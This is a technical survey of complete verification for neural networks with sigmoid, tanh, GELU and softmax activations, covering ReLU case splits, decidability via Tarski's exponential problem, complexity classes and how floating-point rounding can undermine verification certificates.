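# Complete verification of neural networks with smooth activations, attention and recurrence

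## Complete verification and why it relies on piecewise linearity

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a stated property on every input in a given region. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, and testing covers only the ones that somebody tries. A typical property is that a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of this kind for prototype networks with 300 neurons each.

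A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. A complete verifier, the strongest kind, always finishes with a correct yes or no. Complete verifiers exist for networks with ReLU activations because such a network consists of finitely many linear pieces. Many networks instead use curved functions, multiply intermediate values (as the attention layers of a transformer do), or feed their own state back in at each time step. The argument for complete verification does not apply to networks with curved functions or such products, because they are not piecewise linear. Feedback poses a different problem, because the number of steps may have no limit.

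### Networks, queries and margins

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, to which the neuron applies a fixed activation function. The output layer computes its weighted sums but applies no activation function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) restricts all weights and biases to rational numbers, so a program can read the network exactly.

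A verification query consists of an input region and a property, and the verifier determines whether any input in the region makes the network violate the property. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input coordinate, and the property is a linear inequality on the outputs. For an image classifier and a photograph of a cat, the box might let every pixel change by at most a small ε, and the property would require the score for "cat" to stay above the score for every other class. Specifications in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, describe violations of the property, so a query is satisfiable when some input in the region violates the property and unsatisfiable when the property holds.

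Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce every such query to finding the minimum of a single output. If the property is c·y > b for an output vector y, they append a neuron that computes c·y − b. The property holds exactly when the minimum of this new output over the region is positive. This minimum is the margin, the smallest amount by which c·y exceeds b. It is negative if some input makes c·y less than b. If it is zero, c·y ≥ b holds throughout the region but c·y > b does not.

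A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it ends every query with a correct answer, either a proof or a counterexample. Isac and colleagues use the terms differently. They call a verifier sound if all its answers are correct, both proofs and counterexamples, and complete if it always terminates. A verifier with both of their properties is complete in the first sense.

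### The ReLU case split

The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), has two linear phases. When the pre-activation is positive the neuron is active and returns z unchanged. When it is negative the neuron is inactive and returns 0. A small network from Bunel and colleagues shows what follows. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons:

y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

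The claim to verify is that y > −5. Each of the two neurons has two possible phases, which gives four cases. Fixing the phases removes both ReLUs from the formula and leaves a linear program, in which a linear function is minimised subject to linear inequalities. The simplex method solves each linear program exactly in finitely many steps.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs in this case | Output | Smallest output |
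|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | −(x₁ + x₂) | −4, at (2, 2) |
| inactive | active | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | −4, at (−2, −2) |
| active | active | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every input in the box belongs to at least one case, so the true minimum is −4 and the claim holds with a margin of 1. If the claim had been y > −3, the first linear program would have returned the point (2, 2) as a counterexample.

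This argument holds for networks of any size. With n ReLU neurons there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Each combination gives a linear program, and some of these programs have no feasible input. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses this bound to prove completeness. In the worst case, the verifier reaches all the fully split cases, discards the infeasible ones by linear programming, and finds the exact minimum on the rest. Katz and colleagues showed that ReLU verification is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network, and the 2³⁰⁰ cases for one ACAS Xu network are far too many to enumerate.

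Verifiers therefore split as late as they can. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a procedure in which the verifier first solves a linear program that omits the ReLU constraints. If the program has no solution, the property holds. If the verifier finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, that solution is a counterexample. The verifier chooses a neuron and splits on its phase only if the solution violates a ReLU constraint.

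Good bounds further reduce the need for splits. In the example, each pre-activation lies between −4 and 4, so each ReLU returns at most 4. Summing these limits gives only y ≥ −8, which is too weak to prove the claim. A better upper bound on each ReLU is the straight line from (−4, 0) to (4, 4). The two lines sum to 4 for every input, which gives y ≥ −4 and proves the claim without splitting into cases. Replacing each ReLU with bounds like these gives a relaxation, which is a simpler set of constraints that allows every true behaviour of the network and possibly others.

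Most of the engineering in current verifiers goes into relaxations, but the case split guarantees completeness. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, still rely on it because fixing a neuron's phase makes the neuron linear and removes its relaxation error. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) likewise bases its completeness argument on the limiting case where every ReLU has been split.

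### Why curved activations have no such split

Besides ReLU, four functions account for much of what verifiers handle in practice. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the formulas for all four in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Unlike the other three, softmax takes a whole vector and returns a vector of positive numbers that sum to 1. The formula for GELU uses the error function, erf(z) = (2/√π)·∫₀ᶻ e^(−t²) dt.

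| Function | Formula | Where its second derivative is zero |
|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) | only at x = 0 |
| tanh | tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)) | only at x = 0 |
| GELU | GELU(x) = x · ½ · (1 + erf(x/√2)) | only at x = √2 and x = −√2 |
| softmax, entry i | e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ)) | as xᵢ varies alone, only where the entry equals ½ |

The last column shows why the ReLU argument fails. If the range of a pre-activation is split into finitely many intervals, at least one has positive length, and tanh is not linear on any such interval. A linear function has a second derivative of zero throughout the interval, while the second derivative of tanh is zero only at a single point. The same reasoning covers sigmoid and GELU. It also covers softmax, because each entry is a shifted sigmoid of its own input when the other inputs are fixed.

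Bunel and colleagues therefore leave sigmoid and tanh networks out of their framework. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* that a single split at 0 makes a ReLU linear on both sides, whereas splitting a curved function leaves two curved functions, and the verifier has to choose where to split. Each further split brings the pieces closer to linear, but no finite number of splits makes them all exactly linear.

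A verifier can still enclose the curve. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, covers the sigmoid with rectangles. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, the encoding allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. A proof from this encoding is valid because the rectangles contain the whole curve, but a counterexample may be spurious because it may use a point in a rectangle that is not on the curve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that case analysis is the natural way to remove spurious counterexamples for piecewise-linear activations, and that S-shaped functions need another kind of refinement.

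The one general argument that complete verification is possible for ReLU networks does not apply to smooth networks, though it may still be possible for them. Isac and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to end with a correct answer on smooth networks.

### A true claim with a small margin

The running example is a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two tanh neurons, with weights 2 and 1, whose outputs it subtracts:

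f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x)

The claim is that f stays below 0.31. This network is simple enough to solve by hand. Write t for tanh(x). The double-angle formula gives tanh(2x) = 2t/(1 + t²), and therefore

f = 2t/(1 + t²) − t = t(1 − t²)/(1 + t²)

The derivative of this fraction with respect to t has the numerator 1 − 4t² − t⁴, which is zero when t² = √5 − 2, or about 0.236. Then t is about 0.486 and x is about 0.531, inside the allowed range. At that point f reaches its maximum of about 0.3003, so the claim is true with a margin of about 0.0097.

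The calculation works because the substitution turns both neurons into fractions of polynomials in one variable. A second layer of tanh neurons would put exponentials inside exponentials, and the substitution would no longer help, so a general-purpose verifier has to use bounds. Bounding each term separately over the whole range gives tanh(2x) ≤ 0.965 and tanh(x) ≥ 0, hence f ≤ 0.965, which is too loose to be useful here. If the verifier instead splits [0, 1] into a hundred equal pieces and bounds f on each in the same way, the largest bound is about 0.308, which proves the claim. The bounds are never exact, but their error only has to be smaller than the margin.

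### A true claim with no margin

Now take a network with two sigmoid neurons, with weights 1 and −1, whose outputs it adds. The claim is that

σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1

The claim can be proved in one line of algebra. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of σ(−x) = 1/(1 + e^x) by e^(−x) gives e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)), and adding σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) gives exactly 1. The claim therefore holds with equality at every x, so its margin is zero. Such a claim is not far-fetched, since Manino and colleagues include a symmetry property of the sigmoid among the test cases of their benchmark.

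Interval bounds cannot prove that σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1. On a piece [a, b] with a < b, the largest value of σ(x) is σ(b), and the largest value of σ(−x) is σ(−a) = 1 − σ(a). The resulting upper bound on the sum is 1 + σ(b) − σ(a), which exceeds 1 because σ is increasing. This bound is about 1.231 on [0, 1] and still about 1.0025 on [0, 0.01].

Linear bounds also fail, because σ is curved. Let U and V be linear upper bounds for σ(x) and σ(−x) on the piece. The proof requires U + V ≤ 1 throughout the piece. Since σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, this holds only if U equals σ(x) and V equals σ(−x) at every point, which is impossible because σ is not linear on any interval. Taking the lowest of several lines for each term does not help, because the result is still piecewise linear and σ is not. Any finite division of the input range into intervals leaves at least one piece of positive length, and the proof fails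 on that piece.

A verifier that repeatedly splits and bounds will therefore run on this claim until its time limit, or forever if it has none. Adding a counterexample search does not help, because no counterexample exists. A verifier that handled the two neurons jointly and used the identity σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x) would finish at once, but it would need a rule for that particular identity.

ReLU networks do not have this difficulty. The claim y ≥ −4 for the earlier two-neuron network also has a margin of zero, and the four linear programs prove it because each returns its exact minimum. Katz and colleagues use a two-neuron ReLU network whose output always equals its input. The claim that the output never exceeds the input therefore holds with equality everywhere, and a finite case split still proves it.

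### Four weaker guarantees

One can keep exact answers by making them conditional on unproved mathematics. Isac and colleagues showed that deciding queries for networks with sigmoid and tanh is equivalent to Alfred Tarski's open problem about the exponential function. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, likewise describe decidability for smooth activations as depending on contested hypotheses.

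Another is exactness up to a tolerance, where the verifier may answer either way when the outputs come close enough to violating the property. Bournez and colleagues prove that a version of this problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU, even in networks only six neurons wide. However, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that loosening the constraints can make an unsatisfiable query satisfiable, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The 2026 competition tightened its rules for that reason.

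A verifier can also drop the tolerance and guarantee termination whenever the margin is nonzero. Repeated splitting can give this guarantee in principle if the bounds tighten towards the true values as the pieces shrink. The guarantee would cover the running example but not the sigmoid identity. Actual tools stop earlier. For example, the method of Shi and colleagues splits until it has a proof or runs out of time. This method is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition.

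The remaining option is to replace the curved activations with simpler pieces and verify the resulting substitute network exactly. The result carries over to the original network only as far as one can bound the difference between the two. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the term "asymptotically complete" for a related approach, in which the approximation error shrinks towards zero as the steps become finer.

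## Whether exact verification with sigmoid and tanh is decidable

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm ends with the correct answer on every instance, and undecidable otherwise. A complete verifier for a class of networks can exist only if verification for that class is decidable. The case split shows that verification is decidable for ReLU networks. Nobody has proved whether it is decidable for deep networks with sigmoid or tanh. This open problem is related to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski asked about the exponential function.

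Some related problems are undecidable. Bournez and colleagues prove this for small ReLU networks that take their own output as input for an unlimited number of steps, and others have proved it for transformer encoders on inputs of any length. Nobody has proved undecidability for a feedforward sigmoid network of fixed size.

### Real arithmetic and the exponential function

Tarski studied statements about real numbers that use only 0, 1, addition, subtraction, multiplication, the relation "less than", logical connectives, and the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists". He found an algorithm that decides whether any such statement is true by removing its quantifiers one at a time. For example, "there exists w with w² + yw + z = 0" is equivalent to y² − 4z ≥ 0, which does not contain w. Once all the quantifiers are gone, only comparisons between specific numbers remain, and a program can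 check those.

A query about a ReLU network is a statement of this kind, because "or" can join the two linear phases of each neuron. So is a query about a network that uses x² as its activation or multiplies two intermediate values. Exact verification is decidable for these networks even though they are not piecewise linear, so curvature alone does not explain the difficulty with sigmoid and tanh.

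Sigmoid and tanh also need the exponential function, exp. Tarski asked whether an algorithm could still decide every statement if exp were added to the permitted operations. Isac and colleagues date the question to the 1950s, and it is still open. Adding the sine function and the constant π as well makes the problem undecidable, because sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number. The language can then express equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm solves all of those. Without sine, the language cannot define the set of whole numbers, since Alex Wilkie proved that any set of real numbers definable with exp consists of finitely many points and intervals.

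### Schanuel's conjecture

Even at one fixed input, it can be hard to determine which of two outputs of a deep sigmoid network is larger. A program can calculate the difference between them digit by digit. If the difference is not zero, enough digits will show its sign. If it is exactly zero, every calculated digit is zero, but no finite number of zeros proves that the rest are zero too. Wurm (2024) therefore warns in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that the comparison may be impossible to decide with some sigmoidal activations.

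Schanuel's conjecture would remove this difficulty. Roughly, it states that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations beyond those forced by the rule e^(a+b) = e^a·e^b. More exactly, it concerns n numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, which means that a sum of rational multiples of them is zero only if every coefficient is zero. According to the conjecture, these numbers and their exponentials include at least n numbers that together satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients except 0 = 0.

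For the numbers 1 and e, the list is 1, e, e and e^e. The conjecture then implies that no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients links e and e^e, but nobody has proved even this case.

Angus Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that Tarski's question has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture is true. They also showed that a positive answer is equivalent to a statement weaker than the conjecture. It concerns n equations in n unknowns and one further expression g, all built from polynomials and exponentials with integer coefficients. The statement is that a program can compute a positive number η such that, at every nonsingular solution of the equations, g is either zero or at least η in size. A program calculating the digits of g at a solution can then stop once it knows the value is smaller than η in size, because the value must be zero.

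### The equivalence with network verification

The theorem of Isac and colleagues concerns networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a fourth activation, the natural-logarithm ReLU or NLReLU:

τ(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1)

They prove that verification of these networks is decidable if and only if Tarski's question has a positive answer.

One half of the proof translates networks into statements about the exponential. A sigmoid neuron y = σ(x) becomes the equation

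(exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x)

and a tanh neuron becomes (exp(x) + exp(−x))·y = exp(x) − exp(−x). For NLReLU the equation is exp(y) = ReLU(x) + 1. Their example is a network with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ between 0 and 1 and the output 4·σ(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃)). The query is whether the output can lie between 1 and 2. After translation it becomes a statement that certain real numbers exist, and an algorithm for Tarski's problem would decide it. Here the answer is easy to find by hand, since setting all inputs to zero gives 4·σ(0) = 2.

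Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) had already used this translation in *Verisig*, a tool for verifying physical systems controlled by a neural network. They concluded that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks of any depth if Schanuel's conjecture holds. A proof that the problem is undecidable would therefore refute the conjecture.

The other half assumes a complete verifier for all four activations and uses it to answer Tarski's question. This is harder because a verification query can only express that suitable numbers exist, whereas Tarski's statements can alternate "for every" and "there exists", and because a network with fixed weights cannot directly multiply two of its values.

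To handle quantifiers, Isac and colleagues rely on another result of Macintyre and Wilkie, about the function e(x) = exp(1/(1 + x²)). A program can convert any statement about this function into an equivalent one that only asserts existence, and an algorithm that decides such statements would also settle Tarski's original question. Every statement about the ordinary exponential also has an equivalent existence statement, but Isac and colleagues know of no general method for finding it.

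It remains to build multiplication and e(x) out of activations, and the logarithm provides both. A query can use an activation in reverse by asking for a number a with σ(a) = x. For x between 0 and 1, this gives

σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x)

2·tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)

τ(x) = ln(1 + x)

and therefore σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + τ(x) = ln x. At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, and their sum is −0.6931, which is ln 0.5. For x above 1, NLReLU gives the logarithm directly as τ(x − 1).

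Products can be expressed with logarithms and addition because, for positive a and b, c = a·b exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. Separate cases handle zero and negative numbers. The equation y = e(x) can then be written as (1 + x²)·ln y = 1, which uses only logarithms and products. The hypothetical verifier could therefore decide every statement in Tarski's problem.

### The role of NLReLU

The second half of the proof needs NLReLU, which is much less common than the other three activations. Tanh cannot replace it because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1 is only a rescaled sigmoid, and without τ the calculation above stops at ln x − ln(1 + x).

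Isac and colleagues acknowledge this and name a proof without NLReLU as future work. They propose combining a decision procedure for real arithmetic with one for sigmoid and tanh networks. The standard way to do this, the Nelson–Oppen method, requires two theories with no symbols in common, but these two share addition and order. There seems to be no published proof that avoids NLReLU, and Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still include NLReLU in the equivalence.

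If the answer to Tarski's question is yes, then exact verification is decidable for networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The converse is unproved, so verification of these networks might be decidable even if the answer is no.

*Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) studies training, the problem of finding weights that fit given data, rather than verification. It proves that training sigmoid networks is decidable exactly when an algorithm can decide all pure existence statements about the exponential. Whether such an algorithm exists is also open. The proof doesn't need NLReLU, because the weights are unknown in training and a weight times an activation is already a product of two unknowns. For sinusoidal activations, the paper proves that training is undecidable.

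### GELU and other activations

The translation into exponentials works for several other functions. Swish, y = x·σ(x), becomes (exp(x) + 1)·y = x·exp(x). Each softmax entry yᵢ satisfies yᵢ·(exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)) = exp(xᵢ).

Exact GELU has no direct translation like the ones above, because the error function in it has no closed formula in terms of polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms. A positive answer to Tarski's question would therefore not by itself settle whether exact verification is decidable for GELU networks. The problem remains open, since the lack of a direct translation does not prove it undecidable.

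Many implementations replace GELU with the approximation

½·x·(1 + tanh(√(2/π)·(x + 0.044715·x³)))

and round √(2/π) to a finite decimal, about 0.79788. Only polynomials and tanh remain, so the translation applies. A proof about this version does not automatically hold for exact GELU, because the two functions differ slightly.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Ivanov and colleagues also prove a result that does not depend on any conjecture: under certain assumptions, verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. In such a network every exponent is a linear combination of the inputs, and the exponential of a sum is a product. For example,

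exp(−(2x₁ + 3x₂)) = (e^(−x₁))²·(e^(−x₂))³

Replacing e^(−x₁) and e^(−x₂) with new unknowns removes the exponential, so Tarski's algorithm for ordinary real arithmetic applies. Fractional weights would give fractional powers of these unknowns, so the proof first divides the inputs by a common denominator.

The claim σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1 shows how much this gains. No amount of splitting and bounding could prove it, because its margin is zero. With y = e^(−x) it becomes

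1/(1 + y) + y/(1 + y) ≤ 1 for every y > 0

and Tarski's algorithm proves this without difficulty.

The same substitution works for the running example, f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x). With y = e^x,

f = 2y²(y² − 1) / ((y² + 1)(y⁴ + 1))

and the claim f < 0.31 becomes a polynomial inequality in y.

The theorem requires that the inputs range over a box, the first-layer weights be rational, and the property refer only to the outputs. This last condition excludes claims such as "the output never exceeds the input", because their translation would contain both x and e^x. The theorem also requires e^b to be rational for every bias b, and e^(l/d) to be rational for every box limit l, where d is the common denominator of the first-layer weights.

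The condition on the biases is severe. A theorem of Ferdinand von Lindemann implies that e^r is irrational for every nonzero rational r. The condition therefore rules out every nonzero rational bias, including every nonzero bias stored in a computer. It also rules out the range [0, 1] of the running example, because e is irrational, although [0, ln 3] would be acceptable. Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild because an arbitrarily small change to the network's parameters can satisfy it. However, a proof for the changed network carries over to the original only if the margin is larger than the effect of the change.

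When the biases and box limits are rational, the same theorem of Lindemann gives a way around the restriction. All the exponential constants are then powers of one number, e^(1/N), for a suitable whole number N. Tarski's algorithm can treat this number as a variable while it removes the quantifiers, which leaves a list of comparisons between polynomials evaluated at e^(1/N). Since e^(1/N) is transcendental, two different polynomials cannot be equal there, so computing enough digits shows which is larger.

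This approach fails at the second hidden layer because the exponents there contain sigmoid outputs, as in exp(1/(1 + y)), so the substitution no longer removes every exponential. Ivanov and colleagues argue that the restriction to one hidden layer is not severe, since such networks can approximate any continuous function. Their argument helps someone who can choose the network, but the approach still does not verify an existing deep network.

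### Wurm's classification by activation function

Decidable problems can still differ greatly in computational complexity. In *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2023) classifies the complexity of verification by activation function, for queries with linear constraints on the inputs and outputs.

The classification uses two complexity classes, NP and ∃ℝ. A problem is in NP if every yes-instance has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For a satisfiable ReLU query, the certificate can be the list of neuron phases, which leaves only a linear program to solve. The class ∃ℝ, named after the existential theory of the reals, consists of the problems that can be translated in polynomial time into the question of whether any real numbers satisfy a given formula of polynomial equations and inequalities (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024, *The Existential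 Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*).

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. ∃ℝ contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers doubt that NP and ∃ℝ are equal, because nobody has found short certificates for ∃ℝ-complete problems. Their solutions can be irrational, as with x² = 2, so writing them out digit by digit does not work.

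| Activation function | Cost of exact verification | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| identity | polynomial time | yes |
| piecewise-linear but not linear, rational coefficients | NP-complete | yes |
| polynomial but not linear | complete for ∃ℝ | yes |
| exponential and various sigmoidal functions | hard for ∃ℝ | open |

Hardness for ∃ℝ is a lower bound and does not imply undecidability, since Tarski's algorithm decides every problem in ∃ℝ. No upper bound is known for the exponential and sigmoidal functions.

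The step from NP to ∃ℝ comes from multiplying unknowns. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, explains that a piecewise-linear network multiplies its values only by constants, so a formula with addition and order can describe it. If the weights are also unknown, the formula must multiply unknowns together, and verification becomes complete for ∃ℝ even when every neuron computes the identity.

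Sigmoids can produce such products with fixed weights. Take x between 0 and 1, and let a and b be the numbers with σ(a) = x and σ(b) = (1 + x)/2. Then a − b = ln(x/(1 + x)), and a third sigmoid gives

w = σ(a − b) = x/(1 + 2x)

It follows that 1 − 2w = 1/(1 + 2x), so the query computes the reciprocal of 1 + 2x, which lies between 1 and 3. Reciprocals and sums are enough for hardness. Wurm cites a theorem that ∃ℝ-completeness already holds for deciding whether numbers in given short intervals between ½ and 2 can satisfy a list of constraints, each of the form u + v = w or u·v = 1. This construction does not replace NLReLU in the proof of Isac and colleagues, because it works only on a bounded range and their proof needs products of arbitrarily large numbers.

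All these results assume exact real arithmetic. In finite-width arithmetic the problem is decidable, though it is PSPACE-complete for some specifications.

### Verification with a tolerance

Allowing a small error removes the dependence on Tarski's question. One way to do this starts with a reduction by Isac and colleagues, which converts any property made of linear inequalities on the outputs into whether a single output can be at least zero. For instance, to require both p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0, they add neurons that compute −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q), which is zero if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. The number of added neurons grows linearly with the length of the property. Allowing a tolerance on the new output then gives an approximate problem that earlier work had shown to be NP-complete. Isac and colleagues note that a more natural tolerance would apply to the value of every neuron,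 and they leave the relation between the two tolerances for future work.

Bournez and colleagues apply the tolerance to the distance between the network's outputs and a forbidden region. An instance consists of a network, a convex input region, a convex forbidden region and a rational number δ > 0. Let D be the smallest distance from any reachable output to the forbidden region. The correct answer is "yes" if D ≤ δ and "no" if D > 2δ. If δ < D ≤ 2δ, either answer is acceptable. This makes it a promise problem, meaning that an algorithm only has to be correct on instances that satisfy a stated condition.

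Because of the gap, approximate calculation is enough. A certificate for "yes" can be an input written with a limited number of digits. If a program computes the resulting distance with an error below δ/2 and accepts values up to 1.5δ, rounding cannot turn a "no" instance into a "yes".

Bournez and colleagues prove this promise problem NP-complete for networks six neurons wide. They set no limit on the number of layers, so narrow networks are not easy to verify. Their theorem requires an activation that is continuous, is not a polynomial, and has a continuous, nonzero derivative around some point. A program must also be able to approximate the activation in polynomial time and bound its steepness on every bounded interval. Tanh, sigmoid and Swish meet these conditions. Exact GELU does too, because the theorem requires only that a program can approximate the error function, not that the function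 has a formula in terms of exp.

In the running example, the forbidden region is all outputs of at least 0.31, so D equals the margin, about 0.0097. With δ = 0.01 an algorithm must answer "yes", even though the claim is true. With δ = 0.005 it may give either answer, and with δ = 0.0025 it must answer "no". A "no" always proves the claim because it rules out D ≤ δ, but a "yes" is not a counterexample, since it shows only that some output comes within 2δ of the forbidden region.

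Users do not know D in advance, so they cannot check whether the promise holds. If D is positive, repeatedly halving δ eventually produces a "no". For σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1, however, D is zero because the output 1 lies on the edge of the forbidden region. The answer is then "yes" for every δ, as it would be for a false claim, so reducing δ cannot distinguish the two cases. A separate search might find a counterexample if the claim is false.

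## Networks as they run in floating-point arithmetic

A deployed network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, often 32, and rounds the result of every operation to fit. This removes the obstacle to comparing two sigmoid outputs in real arithmetic, because a program has only finitely many bits to compare. However, a verifier that ignores the rounding proves a property of a different function from the one that runs.

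### Deciding queries by enumeration

A network with ten 32-bit inputs has at most 2³²⁰ possible inputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. If the network always returns the same output for the same input, a program can check the property on every input. Every query is therefore decidable, whatever the activation functions, but at a billion inputs per second the program would need about 10⁸⁰ years.

Checking every possible value is practical when a network has only one input. The standard 32-bit format has 1,065,353,217 numbers from 0 to 1, so a program could check the running example, tanh(2x) − tanh(x) < 0.31, on all of them within minutes. Manino and colleagues used this kind of brute force to establish the correct verdicts for the activation functions in their benchmark. With two inputs, the same check would take about 36 years at a billion runs per second.

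### Complexity in finite-width arithmetic

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) examines how hard the problem is for algorithms better than enumeration. Its results cover networks with ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, under two kinds of specification. Linear specifications are lists of linear inequalities, while bit-vector specifications can refer to single bits of the inputs and outputs and combine them with AND, OR and NOT.

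| Number format | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| weights already stored in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| format chosen in the query: fixed-point, or floating-point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| format chosen in the query: general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

In the first row, the certificate for a satisfiable query is the violating input. It has few bits, and a program can check it by running the network. The argument does not depend on ReLU, so the problem is also in NP for tanh networks if the tanh routine runs in polynomial time. Over the real numbers, no upper bound on the complexity is known for tanh networks.

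In the second and third rows, the network has rational weights and the query includes the number of bits to use. Specifying million-bit numbers takes only seven decimal digits, so a violating input can be exponentially longer than the query, which makes it too long to serve as a short certificate. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard with bit-vector specifications.

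Alsmann and colleagues prove the matching upper bound for fixed-point numbers. Their algorithm reads the inputs and outputs one bit position at a time, starting with the least significant. It stores only the carries, some rounding information and the phase of each ReLU, never all the bits of a number. This method does not work for general floating-point arithmetic, because adding two numbers with different exponents means shifting one of them, possibly by exponentially many places. The best known upper bound for general floating-point arithmetic is NEXPTIME, the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time if it may guess a certificate of exponential length.

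Wurm cites this work for PSPACE-completeness with bit-vector specifications, a result that applies only to the second row. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase from NP to PSPACE to the richer specifications rather than to finite precision. Their first row shows that the increase also requires the number format to be chosen in the query. For an existing network stored in 32-bit numbers, verification is in NP with either kind of specification.

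### How execution departs from real arithmetic

Computing a ReLU adds no rounding error, because max(0, z) returns either 0 or z, and both are already floating-point numbers. All the rounding error in a ReLU network comes from its weighted sums. But the exact value of tanh(z) is almost never a floating-point number, so a library routine has to approximate it.

Manino and colleagues explain that the behaviour of the C library's mathematical functions depends on the implementation. The documentation of one library, MUSL, states only that most functions should have a small error in the last place. Another, CORE-MATH, is designed to return the representable number nearest to the exact value, which is called correct rounding. A network with the same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines that use different libraries.

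Such differences matter, for example, to the claim σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1, which has a margin of zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart just below 1 and 2⁻²³ apart just above it. If a library rounds both sigmoids correctly, their errors add up to at most 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁶, which is less than half the distance from 1 to the next number above it. The sum therefore never rounds to more than 1, and the claim holds. If the library instead returns a value for σ(x) two places (2 × 2⁻²⁴) above the correctly rounded one, the sum rounds to 1 + 2⁻²³ and the claim is false.

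The order of additions can also change the result of a sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluated from left to right gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five PyTorch implementations of the same convolutional layer, two for CPUs and three for GPUs, and found that their outputs usually differed slightly. On parallel hardware, the order of additions can change from one run to the next. Both effects can change softmax outputs, because each output is one library exponential divided by a sum of many.

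Manino and colleagues give a small case in which rounding destroys a property. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), is a cheap replacement for the sigmoid, and over the real numbers it increases everywhere. Take x = 15 and a slightly larger 32-bit number, 15 + 3·2⁻²⁰:

- At 15 the denominator is exactly 16, and the result is 0.9375.
- At 15 + 3·2⁻²⁰ the denominator should be 16 + 3·2⁻²⁰. Numbers above 16 are 2⁻¹⁹ apart, so it rounds up to 16 + 4·2⁻²⁰.
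- The denominator has now grown too much for the numerator, and the result is about 0.93749994.

The larger input gives the smaller output, so a real-arithmetic proof that SoftSign never decreases is correct but does not apply to the program.

### False certificates

Rounding can also make a verifier certify a network as robust when the running network is not. Jia and Rinard demonstrated this on MIPVerify, a complete verifier for ReLU networks that encodes the neuron phases as integer variables and passes the problem to a commercial solver. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, so the margin was almost zero. They then used the verifier to find an image in the region where the margin was nearly at its minimum, and added random changes of around 10⁻⁷ to its pixels until the running network misclassified it.

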